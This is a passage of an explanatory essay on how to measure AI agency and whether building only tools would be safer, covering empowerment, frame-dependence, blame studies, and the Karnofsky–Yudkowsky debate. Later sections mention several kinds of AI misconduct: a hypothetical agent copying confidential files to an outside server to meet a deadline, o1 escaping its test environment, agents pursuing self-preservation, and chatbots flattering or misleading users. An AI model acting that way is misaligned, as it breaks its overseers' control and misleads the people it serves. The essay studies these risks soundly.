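Dung does not assume that any two systems can be ranked by how much of an agent they are, since each may be ahead in some respects. The profile also shows differences that a single label would hide. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, has almost no efficacy but equals anyone else in the other respects. Dung accepts that such a person has diminished agency. That sounds wrong if it means that they have become less of an agent, but reasonable if it means that they have fewer ways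 to act.

Dung's treatment of planning also has an odd result. Dung follows Butlin in requiring that the system has learned some of the connections between its steps, so an engine that looked twenty moves ahead using only its programmers' rules would score zero for planning.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe AI agents using four scales from 0 to 5, designed to help regulators. One scale, autonomy, measures how far a system acts without direction. Another, goal complexity, runs from pursuing one simple aim, through breaking an aim into sub-goals and balancing them, to generating new goals without limit. A third, generality, runs from doing a single task to doing everything people can do with their minds.

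Efficacy depends on how much a system can change and where. A system that can only observe scores 0. One with a narrow range of effects scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if people have to turn its output into real changes, and 3 if it acts on the physical world directly. Intermediate effects add one point to each of those last three scores, and comprehensive effects add two.

The taxi and language model scores in the table below come from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. An asterisk marks a judgement that applies their definitions to a system they did not score. The judgements for the chess engine follow their scores for AlphaGo.

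| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1* | 3* | 1* | 1* |
| Chess engine playing a match | 3* | 1* | 2* | 1* |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | 4* | 3* | 2* | 1* |
| Driverless taxi (Waymo) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Language model in an agent loop (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Some of these systems can be ranked. The taxi scores at least as high as the vacuum cleaner on every scale, and the vacuum cleaner at least as high as either the thermostat or the chess engine. But the language model is more general than the taxi and less autonomous, so neither is more of an agent overall. The language model here, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is several generations old, and a current model would probably score higher.

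Several of the judgements are debatable. The thermostat gets 1 for autonomy because it does a single automatic task, but it does that whole task unsupervised, which sounds more like a 4 or 5. It gets the same efficacy score as a language model that can operate a computer, because the thermostat acts on the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that their efficacy scores are only a starting point and that the balance between simulated and physical settings may need adjusting.

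Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's measure of efficacy can move in the opposite direction to Dung's, because theirs concerns how much a system might affect the world, while his concerns how much of the effect is the system's own doing. If a chess engine stops playing matches and is used by an analyst instead, its score on their measure would rise from 1 to 2, because it leaves a closed game and begins to influence a person. By Dung's measure it would lose the little efficacy it had, because a person now has to act on its suggestions.

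Neither set of scales covers everything that matters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no scale for learning, so stopping a system from learning would not directly change its profile. Shea (2026) argues in *Representation and Agency* that accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked unity of purpose, meaning how far a system's representations are consistent and its behaviour serves the same ends. The CoinRun player, for example, was skilled and fully autonomous inside its game, but its two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin.

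Scales of agency still require at least one yes-or-no judgment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that an entity with no goal is not an agent at all, so giving the thermostat 1 for goal complexity already assumes that it has a goal.

### Shaping the world and being shaped by it

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention empowerment as one way to measure efficacy more rigorously. Empowerment is how far a system can influence what it will later observe. A car with a full tank has more empowerment than the same car with an empty one, because it can bring about more outcomes. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) pairs empowerment with plasticity, which is how far a system's observations influence its actions.

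Both quantities use *directed information*. Let $A_1, \dots, A_n$ be a system's actions and $O_1, \dots, O_n$ the observations that follow them. The information that flows from actions to observations is

$$I(A \to O) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\, O_i \mid O_{1:i-1})$$

Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next observation that earlier observations had not. The sum of these terms is the empowerment of a system with one particular policy. If the system could follow any of several policies, its empowerment is the largest sum that any of them achieves. Plasticity is the same kind of sum, but it measures how much observations reveal about later actions.

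In the paper's example, a mouse lives in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light that is either on or off. In the room at the far left, the lever does nothing, and a coin toss decides the light. In the room at the far right, the mouse controls the light completely. The mouse's control increases gradually in the rooms between them, from left to right.

Suppose that in the middle room the mouse's choice sets the light half the time and the coin sets it the other half. The light then matches the mouse's choice 75% of the time. If the mouse chooses on and off equally often, each choice carries about 0.19 bits of information about the light. A light with two equally likely states can carry only 1 bit, so at most 0.81 bits are left that could tell the mouse something new and influence what it does next. The more of the bit the mouse controls, the less it can learn from the light, from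 the most at the far left, where it has no control, to nothing at the far right, where it has full control.

Abel and colleagues prove that a trade-off of this sort always exists. For any system and environment,

$$\text{empowerment} + \text{plasticity} \le m$$

where the limit $m$ depends on the number of steps and on how many different actions and observations are possible. In some cases either quantity can reach $m$ by itself, which forces the other to zero. But the limit applies only when one measures both over the same stretches of time. The mouse can spend the morning learning in the left-hand rooms and the afternoon controlling lights on the right.

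They also prove that a system's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob are playing poker, Bob observes Alice's actions, so her influence over him equals his openness to influence by her. More chips give Alice more possible bets, which increases both her empowerment and the extent to which Bob can respond to her.

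Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some empowerment and some plasticity. This excludes a welding arm that repeats a stored path whatever happens, because it has no plasticity. But their own result implies that whenever a system has both, so does its environment. If the mouse is an agent, the corridor of lights is one too. We need something else, presumably a goal, to distinguish the agent from its environment.

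The numbers also depend on which alternatives one considers. A thermostat with a fixed rule and no randomness has no empowerment in the narrow sense, because the temperature readings already determine its switching, which therefore adds no information. It has some if one also considers the other rules its maker could have given it. For the same reason, a chess program has no plasticity against an opponent that always gives the same reply to the same moves, although the program responds to every move the opponent makes. Abel and colleagues admit that such results look puzzling. They suggest measuring effects on a system's memory instead of its actions, or considering a range of possible environments, though someone still has to choose that range.

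### A thermostat in two frames

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by many of the same researchers, argues that choices like this are unavoidable. Abel and colleagues expand the three conditions from *Defining Agency* to four by separating having a goal from adapting in pursuit of it. They argue that checking any of the four requires first making a commitment that the system itself does not settle, and they call a set of such commitments a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

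The clearest example is the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick may count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, the random number generator used by a learning program may belong to the agent or to the environment. Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour is also difficult because any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything, so an observer needs some extra principle to prefer one goal to another.

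A thermostat set to 20°C shows how much can depend on the frame, even if the boundary stays in the same place:

| Condition | A frame in which it is an agent | A frame in which it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The box on the wall | The box on the wall |
| Source of its action | Only the temperature and the switch are in the description, so the box decides when to heat | The engineer's design is in the description too, so the box carries out the engineer's decision |
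| Goal | Any state that it reliably brings about counts, so its goal is a room at 20°C | A goal counts only if it predicts better than a simple rule, and "below 20, heat" does just as well |
| Adaptation | Switching on at 18°C and off at 22°C counts | Only a change in the rule counts, and the rule never changes |

The thermostat is the same in both columns. On an ordinary winter day the predictions are also the same, because in both frames the heating comes on at 18°C.

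A thermostat's goal and its rule lead to different predictions if, as in Kenton and colleagues' example, someone replaces the heater with a cooler. An observer who relied on the goal would expect the thermostat to stop cooling a cold room, while one who relied on the rule would correctly expect it to continue. A person in the same room would notice the mistake and turn the cooler off, so a description of the person without a goal would predict the wrong behaviour. Observers can therefore choose how to describe a system, but some descriptions predict its behaviour better than others.

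Abel and colleagues accept that predictive power might be a good way to select a frame, and point to Dennett's intentional stance as a version of this idea. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, goes further and treats talk of agents as a kind of compression that people choose because it predicts well in a particular context. Dung also starts from Dennett but denies that a goal exists only relative to an interpreter. The stance lets us notice a pattern in behaviour that is there whether or not anyone takes the stance. If a taxi reaches the station despite two closed roads, we could have predicted this by knowing that it was heading for the station, but not from a list of its last hundred turns.

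Some of the commitments may also be less arbitrary than they look. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) proposes a mathematical way to find boundaries, in which a pattern counts as one thing if each part makes every other part more probable. The idea is that partial organisms are much rarer than whole ones. Suppose that the front half of a cat turns up in one place in a thousand, and so does the back half. If the halves were independent, they would turn up together in one place in a million. But nearly every front half has a back half attached, so the two belong together without an observer having to decide that they do.

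Soap bubbles pass Biehl's test, so the method identifies things in general, not only agents. The calculation is also infeasible for large systems without major approximations, and someone must first choose the variables that describe the world. Even so, the method narrows the range of sensible boundaries, as does Barandiaran and colleagues' point that a cell builds its own membrane.

The phrase "reference frame" comes from physics, where a measurement can depend on the frame without being arbitrary. A passenger walking along a train moves at one speed relative to the seats and another relative to the platform, but both speeds are facts, and anyone who knows the train's speed can calculate one from the other. Abel and colleagues don't yet have a comparable rule for translating a verdict about agency from one frame to another, so the comparison with physics is still mostly a hope.

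The remaining dependence on viewpoint comes mostly from the question being asked. A description of a thermostat can leave out the engineer if the question is how warm the bedroom will be tonight, but not if it is why every thermostat in the building switches on too late. Once the question is fixed, how well a description with a goal answers it is a matter of fact and of degree. Some conventions still have to be chosen, such as how heavily to penalise a complicated goal, and these can determine whether a thermostat counts as an agent. They make almost no difference for a cat, because any description of a cat that leaves out its goals will either be enormously long or predict badly.

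### How people decide

Most people don't deliberately choose whether to see something as an agent. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a small circle move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. When asked to write down what happened, all but one of the 34 students in the first group described living beings, usually people. Many said the large triangle was bullying the other two shapes. The shapes had no goals of their own, but their movement was enough for the students to see chasing and hiding. Seeing agency this readily is useful when the moving thing is an animal, but it means that bystanders' impression of a robot as an agent is weak evidence that it is one.

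People don't treat robots exactly as they treat other people, though. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, describe earlier studies with mixed results. In one on moral dilemmas, participants blamed a robot more than a human for not choosing to save the greater number. In another, on a farming decision, participants blamed a robot less than a human or a company that had made the same choice. In a third, people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human involved less accountable.

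Carro and Lagnado's own experiments vary how much an AI decides. About 160 people from Britain and the United States each read one of three stories in which an AI steals money by hacking bank accounts. In one version the user tells it to make money this way. In another the user asks it only to make money, and the AI picks the method. In the last, the AI works out that money would increase its influence in society and chooses both the goal and the method. Participants then rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100:

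| What the AI decided | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor method | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The method | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The goal and the method | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Letting the AI choose the method moved most of the blame from the user to the AI. Letting it choose the goal as well did not significantly change how far people saw it as the cause, although philosophers tend to consider choosing one's own goals the bigger step. However, the user's request also changed, from ordering a crime in the first story to asking for something harmless in the second, so some of the shift in blame may reflect what the user did wrong.

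A further experiment, with 160 participants, swapped the roles of the human and the AI. A human who hacked the accounts on an AI's orders received a blame rating of 87, compared with 47 for an AI that followed a human's orders. This suggests that people expect a human to refuse such an order, and that they treat an obedient AI more like an instrument.

The gap was similar when the hacker had chosen the method. When a human asked an AI to make money and the AI turned to crime, the human was still rated 51 as a cause. When an AI made the same request and a human turned to crime, the AI was rated only 27. People apparently treated the AI as something between an agent and a tool, since they saw a human's free choice as breaking the link with whoever made the request, but an AI's choice as breaking it only partly.

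These are ratings of short stories, and a jury that had heard weeks of evidence might judge differently. But the ratings also changed with how the AI was divided up in the story. When Carro and Lagnado described it as a language model that planned the theft and a separate "agentic tool" that carried it out, participants rated the tool as more of a cause than the model, 78 to 69, although the model had worked out the steps. The user's rating fell to 25, from 51 with the undivided AI. The division was the main change between the two versions, since the user made the same harmless request and it led to the same theft. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, though, because the participants were a different and somewhat older group.

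## Would it be safer to build only tools?

One way to keep people responsible for what AI does is to build systems that never act. Karnofsky (2012), then a co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in a critique of the Singularity Institute, which hoped to build a very powerful AI with goals that were reliably good for people. Karnofsky thought the result was more than 90% likely to be a disaster, even if a hundred well-qualified experts checked those goals and found no fault. Karnofsky argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

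Karnofsky's alternative was an AI that works like Google Maps. The map program scores several routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky describes both kinds of system as a pair of instructions, and only the second instruction differs:

1. Calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data.
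2. In a tool, explain the result to the user, including what the action would probably lead to and which other actions scored well. In an agent, carry out the action.

Karnofsky's examples of tools include the chess engine Rybka, and Stockfish is another when an analyst uses it. Neither of the tool's instructions requires it to bring about an outcome, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user. If it needs more data, it can report that, and people can decide whether to collect it.

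### Advice that nobody can check

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, answered for the institute that the proposal to build only tools sounds safe mainly because it is described in English, where a phrase like "explain the result to the user" hides a hard problem. Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason for the move was a tree of billions of positions. If an AI recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to check that the protein would fold as predicted.

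The obvious remedy, requiring explanations that people understand, would make the system model its user and choose explanations by their effect on that user, which is already much like acting. If it favours explanations that lead to good results, it may give a false one that gets the user to do the right thing. It may also flatter the user if it favours explanations that leave them happy.

Yudkowsky also denied that software normally gives advice, saying that computers reallocate their memory and cars correct a skid without asking anyone. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator says that a script that reliably gives the right answer usually soon gets permission to act on it. The administrator learned to grant that permission safely only through "long experience and many errors".

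The difficulty of checking an answer varies a lot between tasks. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the two prime factors of a very large number. For these tasks, a tool seems about as safe as Karnofsky hoped. A laboratory could also test the protein before any patient received it, though someone would have to make it first. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for long plans whose flaws appear only when people carry them out.

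Current AI training methods also weaken Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to deceive. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, whereas nobody trained Google Maps to please drivers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, point out that this rewards answers for their effect on the person judging them, and they cite chatbots' flattery as a current example of the harm. A chatbot that only answers questions may therefore still have learned to influence people.

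### Why people might choose agents anyway

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, accepts that tools might be safer but doubts that people will stick to them. One reason is economic. Suppose a person's approvals take up a fraction $h$ of the time a job needs, and better AI makes the rest of the job $s$ times as fast. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

If a person's approvals take up half the time spent on a task, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. The better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the need for approval.

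The person using a tool may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", players can consult a chess engine during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the engine's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

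Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns faster when it can choose its data and computations. Suppose a learner wants to know the temperature at which a material fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If it always tests halfway between the highest temperature known to be safe and the lowest known to cause failure, ten tests narrow the answer to within a degree, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If it tested random temperatures instead, it would typically need about 2,000 tests to get that close. A system can likewise benefit from choosing how long to think about a question, which parts of an input to examine, or when to search a database. Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so it should never do worse than a tool once it has learned when acting doesn't help.

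This second argument only supports letting a system choose what to study, not giving it wider powers to act. A system can choose which temperature to test without being able to send email. AlphaZero became far stronger by generating all its own training games, though it couldn't affect anything except a board. A developer could let a system make choices like these and still leave every decision outside the laboratory to people.

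### Which predictions have held up

Events have confirmed the economic argument. Early language models did little more than answer questions, much as Karnofsky expected, but developers soon put them in agent loops. In 2025, Mitchell and colleagues noted that technology companies were holding back agents that could buy things on their own, because an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. Stein's count showed that developers have since published many more payment tools, though some of these may still require a person's confirmation.

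The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. Language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting existing text, which is how a tool would learn. Reinforcement learning then made them much better at using that knowledge. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a more recent statement of Yudkowsky's side of the debate, argues that training for effectiveness also makes systems more driven, whether or not their developers want that. Its example is o1, an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. But it also points out that companies are deliberately making AIs more agent-like because users want that, so it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from training for effectiveness alone.

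### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to be a large collection of services, each with a bounded job, rather than the single mind with aims of its own that much of this debate assumes. To develop a drug, a laboratory might use one service to propose molecules, another to predict side effects and a third to design a trial. Each would stop when it finished its task, and none would need the goal of getting the drug to patients. *Book Review*, a discussion of Drexler's report on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes this as a future in which AI looks much as it does now, but better, and gives Google Translate as an example. A translation program could surpass every human translator without having any goals of its own.

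Drexler knows arguments like Gwern's and still expects narrow services to win economically. Drexler also does not dismiss the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as saying that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated".

The industry has followed only part of this plan. Developers sell AI as services, but the same general models now translate, write code and plan, so there is less specialisation than Drexler expected. Services with bounded tasks can also combine into a system whose task is open-ended. A company could connect a service that finds customers to one that writes to them and one that takes payment, and leave all three running overnight. The combined system would pursue sales even though none of the services does so alone, much as the chess engine and its bridge program together try to win for one side.

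### A machine that explains and predicts

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI. They argue that an AI can cause a catastrophic loss of control only if it combines intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning ways to affect the world. Their design keeps the intelligence, aims to remove the goals, and limits the affordances to giving probabilities.

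One part of the system proposes theories $T$ to explain the data $D$, and weighs them by

$$P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-\ell(T)} \, P(D \mid T)$$

where $\ell(T)$ is the theory's length in bits. Short theories that fit the data get the most weight. The other part answers questions by averaging over the theories. Suppose two theories are equally long and fit equally well, but one gives a treatment a 1% chance of causing harm and the other 60%. The system should answer 30.5%. A conventional network might settle on either theory and report 1% with confidence.

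Several features are meant to stop goals from creeping in:

- The system learns from a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens after it gives an answer counts towards its training. By Butlin's test, too, this would not produce an agent.
- It treats a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as true. A model that learns to continue a liar's text learns to lie, whereas this one has to explain why the person lied.
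- It keeps no memory from one question to the next.
- A theory with a hidden agenda would be longer. Ten extra bits divide its initial weight by 1,024.

Predictions can still change what they predict, as when a forecast helps a candidate win an election. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer.

The 2026 paper on a "disinterested" predictor states the safety argument as a theorem. To be dangerous, a predictor would have to understate risks across many questions in a coordinated way. Such patterns are rare among possible predictors, and nothing in the training rewards them, so under the paper's assumptions training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The theorem doesn't cover misuse or mistakes caused by too little data. There is still no finished method for sorting raw text into facts and claims, only a list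 of requirements for one.

### Does a predictor in a loop stay a tool?

Turning a predictor into an agent takes very little work. Bengio and colleagues say so themselves: someone could repeatedly ask it what would best achieve a goal, carry out the answer, and feed back the results. In symbols, a loop program with a goal $g$ and a record $h_t$ of everything so far picks

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; P(g \mid h_t, a)$$

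which means the action that makes the goal most probable. Ruoss and colleagues' chess player already works much like this, since a few lines of code turn its network's predictions into moves.

The predictor inside the loop is still the same tool, but the whole system is an agent. Such an agent is better than one whose goals came out of its training, because its goal is written in the loop program, where people can read and change it. But it can still choose bad means to that goal. If it were asked to finish a report by Friday, it might predict a 70% chance of success from working as usual and a 90% chance from copying confidential files to a faster outside server, and it would then copy the files.

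Bengio and colleagues would have the predictor check each action as well. If the server had a 5% chance of causing serious harm and the limit was 0.1%, the loop would have to work as usual. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the same arrangement for an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and a separate layer compares them with fixed limits before allowing the installation. A limit on each action doesn't limit the total risk, though. If an agent takes 200 independent actions, each with a 0.1% chance of harm, the chance that at least one does harm is about 18%. The predictor would also have to judge the whole plan, including harm from combining steps that are safe on their own.

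*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool may recommend this change itself. If its owner asks for the best plan using the resources they have, the tool should take into account that one of those resources is a very capable AI. The best plan may then be to let that AI run things. The tool could recommend this without any wish for power, simply because it is the correct answer, and the outcome would then depend on whether the owner agrees.

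### How much should people delegate?

Mitchell and colleagues object to *fully* autonomous agents, but they don't ask developers to build only tools. They define a fully autonomous agent as a system that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. At the level below, an agent decides what to do, when and how, but developers decide which functions it can use, so they can still block it from contacting strangers, for example. The paper reviews fourteen values, including privacy, security and accuracy, and finds that many risks grow as people give up control, while full autonomy brings no clear benefit. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake.

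The example is a good argument for independent checks, but these need not always be human. The people in 1980 had other warning systems to consult, and the remote helper who told a Waymo taxi that a school bus had no active signals made things worse. Whether a system writes code is also an imperfect sign of how dangerous it is. The agents that killed the Ender Dragon wrote thousands of programs but could not harm anything outside the game. An agent with one ready-made payment function can empty an account without writing any code.

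A self-driving taxi illustrates the case for delegation. The passenger needs to be able to set the destination, stop the car and get out, but can't specify every manoeuvre and wouldn't want to. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 28 metres in the two seconds it might take to read and approve a request to brake. Having to approve each step would make the ride more dangerous, and would give the passenger extra control only over decisions for which the car has better information.

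A taxi is a favourable case, however, because its job is narrow, its passengers agree on what a good ride is, and developers can test it over millions of miles. A personal agent with access to someone's email can do many more things, and its user may not discover a tactless message or a bad purchase for days. It makes sense to let the agent take reversible steps freely and to require approval only for those that are hard to undo, as long as the requests are few enough that the user actually reads them.

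Developers could also write rules for their models that put human control above finishing a task. These rules would require a model to accept shutdown even if it was sure of its goal, and to fail at a task rather than work around a limit.

### Which property carries the risk?

An autonomous system can be dangerous even without a goal. A welding arm may crush someone who walks into its path, so factories put a fence around it. The fence works because the arm never looks for a way past it. A system that pursues a goal might look for one if the fence blocks its goal, and it may find a gap that the designers missed. Goal pursuit therefore makes ordinary precautions unreliable, and it seems to account for most of the risk specific to agents. But it does harm only if the system can affect something that matters, so AlphaZero is harmless even though it tries to win every game it plays.

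Autonomy mainly determines how far a system gets before anyone notices a problem. Learning matters earlier, because a system can learn a goal that its developers didn't intend, as the CoinRun player did. Freezing such a system stops it from changing further but preserves the wrong goal. If it keeps learning, the system in use may no longer be the one its developers tested.

Instructions don't determine what goals a system will pursue, either. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that AI agents can pursue goals nobody gave them, such as self-preservation.

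Karnofsky's proposal removes autonomy but leaves any learned goals in place, so it protects people only while they check the advice and nobody adds a loop that acts on it automatically. Scientist AI targets the goals themselves, which would give more lasting protection if it works, but nobody has yet built the full system. A rule that a model must fail at a task rather than work around a limit also restrains its pursuit of goals, but the model has to be trained to follow the rule. Autonomy is much easier to control than goals, since a user can withdraw an agent's access to a bank account in a minute. The user can restore that access just as quickly, perhaps after tiring of the agent's requests for permission.
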